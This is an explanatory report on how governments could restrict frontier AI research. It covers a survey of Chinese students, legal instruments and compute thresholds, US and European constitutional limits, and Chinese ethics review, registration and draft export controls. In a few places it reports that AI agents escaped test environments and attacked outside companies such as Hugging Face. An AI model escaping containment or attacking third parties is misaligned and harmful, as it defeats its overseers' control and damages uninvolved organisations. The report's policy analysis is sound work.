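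Censorship makes the range of opinion harder to judge. State newspapers choose which experts to quote, and Liu broke off a passage about communism in his blog post because he feared censors would block it. An expert who thought China should unilaterally stop frontier training would have good reasons not to publish the idea.

### What students at two elite universities think

Corvino and Li surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking universities from 18 to 20 April 2024 and published the results with the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. They recruited through online forums open only to current students, paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan, and received 1,028 valid responses, about half from each university.

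| Question or statement | Agree or support | Neutral or unsure | Disagree or oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US | 26% | 14% | 61% |
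| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |

The students were much less keen on a pause than Americans had been a year earlier. A YouGov poll in 2023 found 58 to 61 percent of Americans in favour, depending on the wording, and Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51 percent. But those polls surveyed American adults in general rather than elite students, which may explain part of the difference.

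Even so, more than a third of students at the universities that train many of China's AI researchers supported a worldwide pause, which is more than one might expect from the official line. Half as many thought AI could threaten humanity, so some supporters must have had other reasons for wanting a pause. When Corvino and Li asked which AI risks concerned the students most, surveillance or loss of privacy came first.

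The sample cannot show what the Chinese public thinks, let alone the officials who would decide on a restriction. Because the students chose whether to take part, the margin of error for a random sample of this size, about three percentage points, does not apply. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that fear of repercussions may have led some to give acceptable answers, especially on government regulation and on cooperation with the United States. The students answered before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two years before AI agents attacked outside companies. These two events could have shifted their views in opposite directions.

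An earlier survey, which Corvino and Li also describe, separated research from use more clearly. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked Chinese respondents about "pausing giant AI experiments". Only 27 percent supported a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and 6 percent supported a six-month halt to all research on large models. But 91 percent agreed that every large model used in social services should have to follow an ethics, safety and governance framework.

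## Legal and administrative ways to restrict research

To restrict frontier research, a government needs a rule that specifies which work it covers, who decides and what happens to a company that disobeys. It can choose from about a dozen instruments, most of which governments already use to regulate drugs, weapons or nuclear power.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | Enforcement | Easiest way around it |
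|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A training run above a compute threshold | Nobody; the developer only reports | Fines | Under-report the compute |
| Licence | A planned run above a threshold, or a listed kind of work | A regulator | Fines, loss of the licence | Train just below the threshold |
| Compute cap | Any run above the limit | Legislators or a treaty body, in advance | Chip tracking, inspections | Hidden or scattered chips |
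| Ethics review | A sensitive research topic | A committee, often the institution's own | Loss of permission or funding | Describe the project as something else |
| Funding condition | A grant or public contract | The agency that pays | Withdrawal of the money | Private money |
| Limit on chips or electricity | A chip purchase or building permit | Trade or planning officials | Refused permits, seizures | Build or rent abroad |
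| Export control | A transfer to a foreign country or person | A trade ministry | Fines, prison | Publish before the control applies |
| Secrecy order | A patent application or sensitive finding | Security agencies | Prison, loss of the patent | Never apply for a patent |
| Liability | Harm to someone | Courts | Damages | A subsidiary with few assets |
| Emergency order | A threat that officials consider urgent | A president or minister | Shutdown, seizure | A court challenge |
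| Criminal ban | A forbidden system or act | Prosecutors and courts | Prison, dissolution of the company | Move abroad |

A single law can combine several of these measures, but strict laws rarely pass in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law.

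### Notification and testing

Under a notification duty, a developer must tell an authority about a large training run but may proceed with it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10^25. Such rules rely on the developer's own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the three jurisdictions it compares has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect unreported runs.

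Tax authorities check people's returns against information from employers and banks. Cloud companies that rent out chips could similarly report on AI developers, and the Biden order assumed they could recognise the relevant training. But some developers, such as Google, own their data centres, and a developer that rents chips could split a training run among several providers so that none of them sees how much computing it uses in total.

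Testing lets the authority measure models itself. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 federal proposal, a developer that deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, about 7 percent of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The fine would also apply only to deployment, so it would put little pressure on a company that kept its model for internal use.

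Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would be milder. According to the law firm King & Spalding, it would give federal officials access to frontier models, but developers would not need approval to release them or have to fix the problems testers found.

### Licences for training runs

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that licensing training runs based on the compute they use would burden few companies, because only a handful can do frontier runs, each once or twice a year. It also suggests supplying the newest AI chips only to developers that accept oversight. This would deny unlicensed companies the hardware to break the law, which is more reliable than fining them afterwards.

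A government could also require permits for work on listed subjects, though such a list can cover only dangers that someone has already thought of. In 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences drafted an AI law with a "negative list" of work that would need a permit before development or release (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). The draft had no official status and did not specify how regulators would compile the list.

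The main difficulty with a training licence is that officials have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), risk mitigation would be acceptable if it ensured that the expected benefits of a model in use outweighed its catastrophic risk. Before training, officials would have to guess both. They would also have a reason to be too cautious, since the public would blame them for approving a dangerous model but might never learn what it lost when they refused a safe one. Drug regulators have the same incentive, but they see the results of clinical trials before they decide.

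### How to decide which models a rule covers

Most proposals use training compute to decide which models need a licence or a report. A developer can estimate it in advance with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. To predict each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

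A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. Many newer models are sparse, which means they contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the formula counts only the active parameters.

Suppose one company trains a dense model with 2 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^26 operations. Another trains a sparse model of the same total size on the same amount of text, with only 50 billion parameters active for each token. Training this model takes 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations, a fortieth as many. The table also includes Meta's Llama 3.1, a real dense model that has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

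| Model | Training compute | Size test: 2 trillion parameters | Compute test: 10^26 | Compute test: 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 trillion parameters | 3.6 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Sparse, 2 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 9 × 10^24 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

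The size test covers both 2-trillion-parameter models, while the 10^26 and 10^25 compute tests cover only the dense one. But the size test excludes Llama 3.1, which took about four times as much compute to train as the sparse model. China's commerce ministry used a 2-trillion-parameter test for models trained on "important data" in its draft export rules of October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft would also cover models that rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, which could include smaller models.

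Some existing models also fall below the lower compute threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, which made its developer famous in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

A fixed threshold also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs become ten times as large in 20 months, and a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers ordinary ones too. A legislator who wants to cover only the leading companies would therefore raise the threshold over time. But developers also need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so a legislator who wants to cover every dangerous model would lower it.

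The two bills differ on who could change the compute threshold. The Sanders–Casar bill would let the head of the new AI department adjust its 10^25 threshold every year. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, Congress would have to approve any change to the 10^26 threshold by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. Frontier compute doubles in six months, and Congress could easily take longer than that to act, but the Sanders–Casar approach would let one official decide whom a criminal law covers.

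Legislators have tried other triggers:

- **Cost.** *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that the vetoed SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million in training costs. At the rental prices given earlier for 10^26 operations, the sparse model would cost only about $13 million to $25 million to train, so this test would miss it as well.
- **The developer's spending.** Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research or computing in a year. This would cover experiments and internal use whatever the size of the model, although a company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries.
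- **Compute and company size together.** In June 2026 Anthropic proposed covering models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, according to Quartz (2026). Small developers would be exempt, but so would the sparse model, even if the largest company in the world had trained it.
- **Capability.** Warner's bill would cover models according to what they can do. This is closest to what legislators care about, but nobody can measure it until the model exists, so it is a poor trigger for a licence to start training.

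Annual spending is the best of these for rules on research, because experiments, the main training run and internal use all happen inside the same company. Compute is still useful as a sign that a particular run deserves attention.

### Compute after the main run

The sparse model's 9 × 10^24 operations cover only its main training run. When reinforcement learning took about 1 percent of all training compute, including it would have raised the total to 9.1 × 10^24. If it takes 10 percent, the total reaches 10^25, and at 20 percent it is about 1.1 × 10^25. Whether the law covers this model therefore depends on which stages count. The EU's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, so inspectors would need records of the later stages.

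*Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to build a model with frontier abilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a trained model, or let the finished model use much more compute while it answers.

Letting a model use more compute for each answer is particularly hard to regulate. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the sparse model needs about 10^11 operations per token, or 10^14 for a 1,000-token answer. If the model first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 100 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong, although its training compute has not changed.

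If a company's internal agents produced 100 trillion tokens in a year, they would use 10^25 operations, more than the model's main training run. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the existing training thresholds counts this computing. A government could make companies report it, but would need some way to distinguish research from customer service, since both run the same model on the same chips.

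### Enforcing a compute cap

Officials enforcing a cap don't have to decide whether a particular model is safe, but they do have to find anyone who exceeds it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes that AI hardware report its use directly to an international agency. The agency and its member countries would agree on limits, which the countries would enforce as domestic law.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most focus more on monitoring known chips than on finding hidden ones. They think governments could control known chips even under a low cap, because inspectors can cut the power to a whole facility as a last resort. Governments could also track new chips from the factory, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography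 machines.

Finding chips that are already in use is harder. The research organisation Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources, so a government could do better. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

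Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 30 percent of their top speed, that many chips would perform 10^25 operations in 39 days and 10^24 in about four. A company could therefore break either limit in a building that satellites might miss, with 0.05 percent of the world's chips. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers.

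A developer could also train a model across many small sites connected over the internet. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests either limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to fit a large model on them, or asking internet providers to look for the data transfers that such training needs. It acknowledges that a skilled developer might disguise those transfers.

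### Limits on chips and electricity

New data centres are much easier to find than hidden ones, because they need building permits and connections to the electricity grid. At the ratio above, 100,000 H100s need about 100 megawatts. Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI.

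Restricting new data centres would slow the growth of computing power, but companies could continue frontier training in the ones they already have. A developer could also free up computing power for research by serving fewer customers. The restriction would affect hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses AI, because officials granting a building permit can't know what the chips will be used for. Rationing chips has similar effects, although an authority that knows the buyers can give priority to some of them.

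### Ethics review, funding conditions and the lessons of biology

In an ethics review, a committee examines a research project before it starts. Hospitals and universities use such committees for experiments on people, but American rules on human subjects generally don't apply when a company trains a model on existing text. A government could extend ethics review to dangerous AI research, as China has begun to do. The committees would need to understand the technology and be independent of the company, but most people who understand frontier training work for frontier developers.

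Biologists have more experience limiting their own research. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976.

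The guidelines required better-sealed laboratories for riskier experiments, along with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and prohibited a few experiments altogether. Each institution needed a biosafety committee and could lose its NIH funding if it broke the rules. The guidelines did not bind companies, though most followed them. As researchers found less danger than they had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules.

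The pause lasted only seven months, and it cost scientists little money because the biotechnology industry barely existed. Most of the relevant laboratories depended on public grants. Scientists also build careers by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to get credit. But an AI company can use a secret model to write code or build the next model. Researchers could also test whether weakened bacteria worked as containment, whereas OpenAI's agents got out of test environments in both July and September 2026.

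The American government later used funding to stop other research at short notice. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for experiments, known as gain-of-function research, that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The NIH ended the pause in December 2017 and instead required extra review before funding such experiments. President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025.

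The agency could act quickly because it paid for the work, but it had no power over privately funded experiments. The pause also required a forecast, because it covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make a virus more dangerous. Scientists and officials still argue about whether American-funded research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan met the definition. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with a rule against experiments likely to produce dangerous abilities.

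Grants give a government little power over AI companies, which fund frontier research from investment and sales. It could instead attach conditions to defence contracts, the use of public supercomputers or subsidised electricity. These conditions would more strongly affect companies that depend on such contracts or resources.

### Export controls and secrecy

Export controls require a company to get permission before it transfers listed goods or technology abroad. They work better for chips, which customs officers can inspect, than for model weights. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes. It fits on a portable drive and could be sent over a fast 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under half an hour.

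The authority also has to decide what counts as an export when nothing physical moves. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that China's interim rules require companies to register before they license a listed technology abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign entity, even if the deal has already begun. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign researcher in the United States as an export. This can directly affect research because frontier laboratories employ many foreigners. Otherwise, export controls mostly leave developers free to train models at home. Both the American and the proposed Chinese controls also exempt published technology.

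Secrecy orders stop people from sharing knowledge at home as well. Under the US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an applicant to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. Several thousand orders are in force. In 1978 one covered a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, but the government withdrew the order after protests. These orders affect publication more than research, because an AI company can avoid them by keeping its method as a trade secret instead of applying for a patent.

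Nuclear physics is the best-known case of scientific secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. By 1940 American scientists had organised a system for withholding papers. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer mentioned fission, and he told Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. The Soviet Union, helped by spies such as Klaus Fuchs, tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

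Secrecy delayed the spread of nuclear weapons somewhat, but controlling materials worked better. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Only large, expensive plants could produce these, and governments owned nearly all of the plants. International inspectors can still count the material today. AI chips are a similar bottleneck, but they also run ordinary software, and private companies own most of them. A finished model can also be copied at almost no cost, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

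Secrecy would also make AI safety harder to check. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI because the company gave outsiders access. If the government classified the details of frontier training, fewer people could look for mistakes.

### Liability, emergency orders and criminal bans

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes. Hugging Face, for example, might sue OpenAI over the July attack. Under a negligence rule, it would have to show that OpenAI had not taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would only have to show that OpenAI's agents caused the damage.

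A developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful during research, without officials having to approve each run. Insurers might also demand precautions. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is too weak for a disaster whose damages would far exceed its assets, and no court could compensate anyone for human extinction. Some laws add penalties that don't depend on harm. A congressional draft described by ArcaMax would require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

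Officials use emergency orders when they think there is no time for the usual process. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress calls the emerging system "de facto licensing" and says it has no explicit authority from Congress. The order restricted access to finished models, but a government could use similar powers to stop a training run. Companies can't plan for such orders if the government hasn't published its criteria.

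Emergency powers can extend to taking over a company. According to a summary on Congress.wiki, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act includes planning for "potential nationalization" if superintelligence seems likely. Nationalization would give the state control of the research but would not necessarily stop it.

A criminal ban threatens individuals as well as companies, and executives cannot treat a prison sentence as a business expense the way they can a fine. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The reported text of the bill is narrower and applies prison to those who recklessly break certain provisions.

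The threat of prison makes the definition of the crime more important. According to the summary, superintelligence includes any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor might argue that some current models already qualify. In The Standard's account of the bill, the system must surpass humans in most fields. An engineer could face prison under the first definition for work that is legal under the second.

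### Constitutional limits in the United States

The First Amendment protects scientific papers and, in part, computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to communicate ideas. In 2001, however, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, reasoning that the order addressed what the program did rather than the ideas it expressed.

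A compute cap would probably survive a free-speech challenge, since it limits the use of machines and applies regardless of what a researcher wants to say. The ban in MIRI's draft treaty on publishing or teaching certain methods would be much harder to defend. U.S. courts presume that government orders to stop publication are unconstitutional, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Restrictions on publishing model weights fall in between. Weights are computer instructions that no human can read, but researchers publish them so that others can study and build on them. No court has settled how much free-speech protection they deserve.

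Reporting duties raise a smaller problem, because the First Amendment also limits what the government can force a company to say. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A requirement to report how many operations a training run used is easier to defend, because the number is a fact and reporting it requires no opinion on a controversial subject.

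The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires criminal laws to be clear enough for people to know what is illegal, which is a problem for a phrase such as "easily be modified". It also generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond when the government takes away its property, though in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. Trade secrets can count as property, so if inspectors made a company's training methods public, the government might have to compensate it.

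A president acting without Congress is in a weaker legal position. In 1952 the Supreme Court blocked President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no law authorised the seizure. A company could make the same argument against an order to stop a training run. But suing takes time, and a company that depends on government contracts or export licences may prefer to obey.

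### Freedom of research in Europe

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research shall be "free of constraint". Article 52 allows the EU to limit this right by law if the limit serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate, meaning that no milder measure would work as well. A government defending a cap on training would therefore have to explain why testing or better security was not enough. Companies could also invoke their freedom to conduct a business, though European courts generally allow more regulation of business than of science.

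Germany's constitution protects research even more strongly, because it lists no grounds for restricting it, so only another constitutional value can justify a limit. Yet since 1991 it has been a crime in Germany to create a human embryo for research, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. Supporters defend the law by citing the constitution's protection of human dignity and the right to life. A government could also cite the right to life to ban the most dangerous AI research, but it would need evidence that the research threatened people's lives and that a less drastic rule would not protect them.

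## What Chinese rules restrict today

China does not cap compute or require a licence for a training run. Its binding rules mostly apply when a company offers a model to the Chinese public or transfers the technology abroad. Before that, the main legal check on research is an ethics review. Mistakes by biologists did more than AI to shape that review.

| Stage | Rule | Status | What it requires |
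|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ethics review measures, 2023 | Binding | Committee approval for sensitive projects, and a second review for seven kinds |
| Research | Ethics measures specifically for AI | Published as a draft in August 2025 | A similar review, adapted to AI |
| Release | Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding | Security assessment and registration of public services |
| Release | Security requirements for generative AI, 2024 | Advisory, but used in registration | Tests of training data and answers |
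| Agents | Policy of May 2026 | Advisory | Direction for officials and companies |
| Agents | Safety standard | Being drafted | Mandatory once adopted |
| Transfer abroad | Interim registration under Announcement 48 | Binding since 16 October 2026 | A filing before listed technology leaves China |
| Transfer abroad | Export bans and licences in Announcement 48 | Draft | Permission for, or a ban on, 23 AI technologies |
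| All stages | Scholars' draft AI laws | Unofficial | In one version, a permit for listed research |
| All stages | Legislation and lifecycle standards | Announced in November 2026 | Not yet settled |

### Ethics review of research

China's Science and Technology Progress Law, revised in 2021, bans research that endangers national security, harms the public interest or violates scientific ethics. Officials can end such a project, recover public money and bar the people responsible from state-funded research for a time. This gives the government a legal basis for stopping a dangerous training run. But the law doesn't define what makes a training run dangerous, so it gives developers little guidance.

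In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, which set out how research is reviewed. China had been tightening its ethics rules since 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. The measures apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. An organisation that does ethically sensitive work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a committee of at least seven people, including outsiders and experts in ethics or law. Researchers apply before they start, and the committee normally decides within 30 days. It then checks approved projects at least once a year.

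Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts, whom the local government or the responsible ministry organises. Four are biological or medical, such as altering the genes of human embryos. The other three involve AI or could do so:

- systems combining people and machines that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or guide opinion
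- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health

Whether a project is on the list depends on how the system could affect people, not on how much computing it uses. A chatbot meant for millions of users could fall into the opinion category. An agent that only writes code inside the company less clearly fits any category. A Chinese developer testing agents like those that attacked Hugging Face would need the second review only if officials decided that a cybersecurity test was a situation with safety risks.

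Research that already needs another official approval is also exempt, if that approval takes ethics into account. A developer could argue that registering its chatbot later is enough to qualify.

The industry ministry has been adapting this procedure to AI, starting with the draft of August 2025. That draft kept the three AI categories for the second review. It also proposed local ethics centres that could review projects for other organisations, which would help small companies without a committee. Reviewers would consider whether the system was controllable by people, fair and explainable. A committee that applied this test seriously could delay a training run, but the draft set no capability level that would require a delay.

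### Registration before release

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration's draft, published that April, covered the development of generative AI products as well as their use to serve the public. The final version dropped development from its scope and exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

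A company can therefore train a model, let its own staff use it and have it help build the next one without registering it under these measures. China's best-known AI rule does not cover the internal deployment that worries Kwon and Casper.

An AI service offered to the public needs a security assessment and registration if it could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators treat ordinary chatbots as such services. The provider applies to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration, which passes the file to the national office. By the end of 2024 the agency had registered 302 generative AI services. A company that builds a product on someone else's registered model can use a simpler local procedure.

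The tests come from a 2024 document by TC260, the standards committee that also writes the Safety Governance Framework. A version became a recommended national standard in 2025. It is formally advisory, but companies follow it because regulators use it to judge applications. It lists 31 risks, most involving illegal, discriminatory or politically unacceptable content.

Some of the tests apply to the training data. If more than 5 percent of the material sampled from a source is illegal or harmful, the developer should not train on that source. Staff also check at least 4,000 items from the whole collection by hand, and at least 96 percent of those must be acceptable.

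Other requirements apply to the finished model. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything sensitive.

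The data tests affect how Chinese companies train models, so the rules start to apply before release. But the tests control what a model learns to say, so a model that was excellent at breaking into computer systems could pass all of them. A developer that failed could keep training while it fixed the answers.

### Rules for agents

Agents are harder to regulate under this system because they can do damage without writing anything a censor would object to. The government issued a policy on agents in May 2026. Such policies set out what the leadership wants from ministries and companies, but they create no offences by themselves.

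The safety standard that officials are now drafting could matter more. Most Chinese standards are only recommended, and companies can lawfully ignore them unless another rule refers to them. Mandatory national standards are binding under the Standardisation Law, and nobody may sell or provide products or services that do not meet them.

Because that wording refers to products and services, the standard may cover only agents that customers use. OpenAI's agents attacked other companies during internal tests, so unless the drafters also cover testing, a Chinese laboratory could have the same accident without breaking the standard.

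### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. According to CSET (2025), which translated the previous edition, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and requires exporters to get a licence for a much longer list of restricted ones.

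In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok, China restricted exports of personalised recommendation technology and AI interfaces by adding them to its export-control catalogue. Both are still listed, according to *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide for Chinese manufacturers. The guide also says that in July 2026 regulators were reported to be talking to the main Chinese AI companies about graded export controls on frontier models.

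The new proposal goes much further. It covers 23 AI technologies and would ban the export of six and require export licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists them in more detail.

| Subject | Export prohibited | Export needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Models trained on "core data" and provided as a service | Models trained on "important data" and provided as a service; core technology of the most advanced models |
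| Agents | High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Task planning, tool use, cooperation between agents and strategic decision-making, above set thresholds |
| Cybersecurity | Generating malicious code that can attack those systems, or altering it to avoid detection | Finding software vulnerabilities, above set benchmarks |
| Synthetic media | Systems at least 95% accurate that check authenticity to protect cross-border transfers of Chinese network data | Detection systems at least 98% accurate; hiding data in images and video |
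| Language and voice | None | Voice recognition of individuals; translation of Chinese and minority languages, above set thresholds |
| Chips and clusters | None | Some designs for AI and memory chips; methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips |

Chinese data law distinguishes "important data" from the more sensitive "core data", which concerns matters such as national security and the foundations of the economy. The draft could restrict a model even if none of the data left China with it, because it covers the model itself. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and then transfers the weights to a foreign customer.

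Models trained on important data are exempt in two cases. The first is that the data is legally available to the public. The second is that the data makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, has not substantially improved core research capabilities in its field, and cannot be reproduced from the model's answers. The developer must also have taken the necessary security measures. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 0.1 percent is 30 billion tokens, or roughly 300,000 books, so the other conditions may be harder to meet than the 0.1 percent limit.

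IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints the Commerce Ministry's answers to journalists about the controls. The ministry said that terrorists or other hostile groups could use some of the technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. This explains the ban on malicious code well, but is a poor explanation for restrictions on translation or memory-chip design. ChinaTalk (2026) sorts the list into controls that protect state security and controls that protect intellectual property, and puts frontier models mainly in the second group.

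The ministry says it is not targeting any country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that this is "more than routine maintenance" because the industries chosen are ones in which China has a growing edge, The Straits Times reports.

### Which frontier models would need a licence

A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three tests:

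- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its capabilities are at a "global leading level", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten

Press accounts differ on how these fit together. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times says the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on important data, and leaves out the compute test. On that reading, a company could freely export an enormous model trained on ordinary data. ChinaTalk, which quotes the draft in Chinese, and both law firms treat the three tests as alternatives and important data as a separate matter. Jincheng Tongda & Neal adds that a model excused under the important-data rule can still fall under the tests for core technology. The reading shared by ChinaTalk and the law firms is therefore much better supported.

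The difference matters because several Chinese models are already large enough. Using figures from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk counts four with more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, plans to build others with 5 to 10 trillion.

No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October 2026. The largest runs took about 2 × 10^25, a fifth as much. The last Qwen model in the list is sparse, and its name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. By the usual formula, Alibaba would have had to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, 11 times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1.

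Developers could avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, since the number is a design choice, as ChinaTalk points out. The ranking test would catch some of these models, because a model can rank in the top ten for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. If a single testing organisation published a top ten for each of the five named measures, the test could cover as many as 50 models, some of them small. The draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count.

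Rankings also change. Akin notes that the test applies at the time of export, so a company might need a licence to export a model's weights in March but not in September, after newer models had overtaken it. That would make it hard for a developer to plan a long contract. The compute and size tests are cruder, but a given model's result doesn't change over time.

Core technology includes a model's weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model better or running it faster. A Chinese engineer who gave a foreign partner only the training method could be making a controlled export. Papers already published would be exempt.

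Getting an ordinary licence takes two steps under China's existing technology export regulations. The exporter first applies for a letter of intent, and officials have 30 working days to answer. Once it has the letter, it can negotiate in substance, sign a contract and apply for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. The two reviews can therefore take about two months, a long delay in an industry where a new model may overtake an old one within a few months.

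### What is already in force

The bans and licences are still proposals. The public could comment on the technologies, thresholds and exemptions until 15 November, according to IT之家's report of the announcement. The ministries do not appear to have adopted a final list since then. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes a proposal, but this is weak evidence because the article reads as if the firm wrote it during the consultation.

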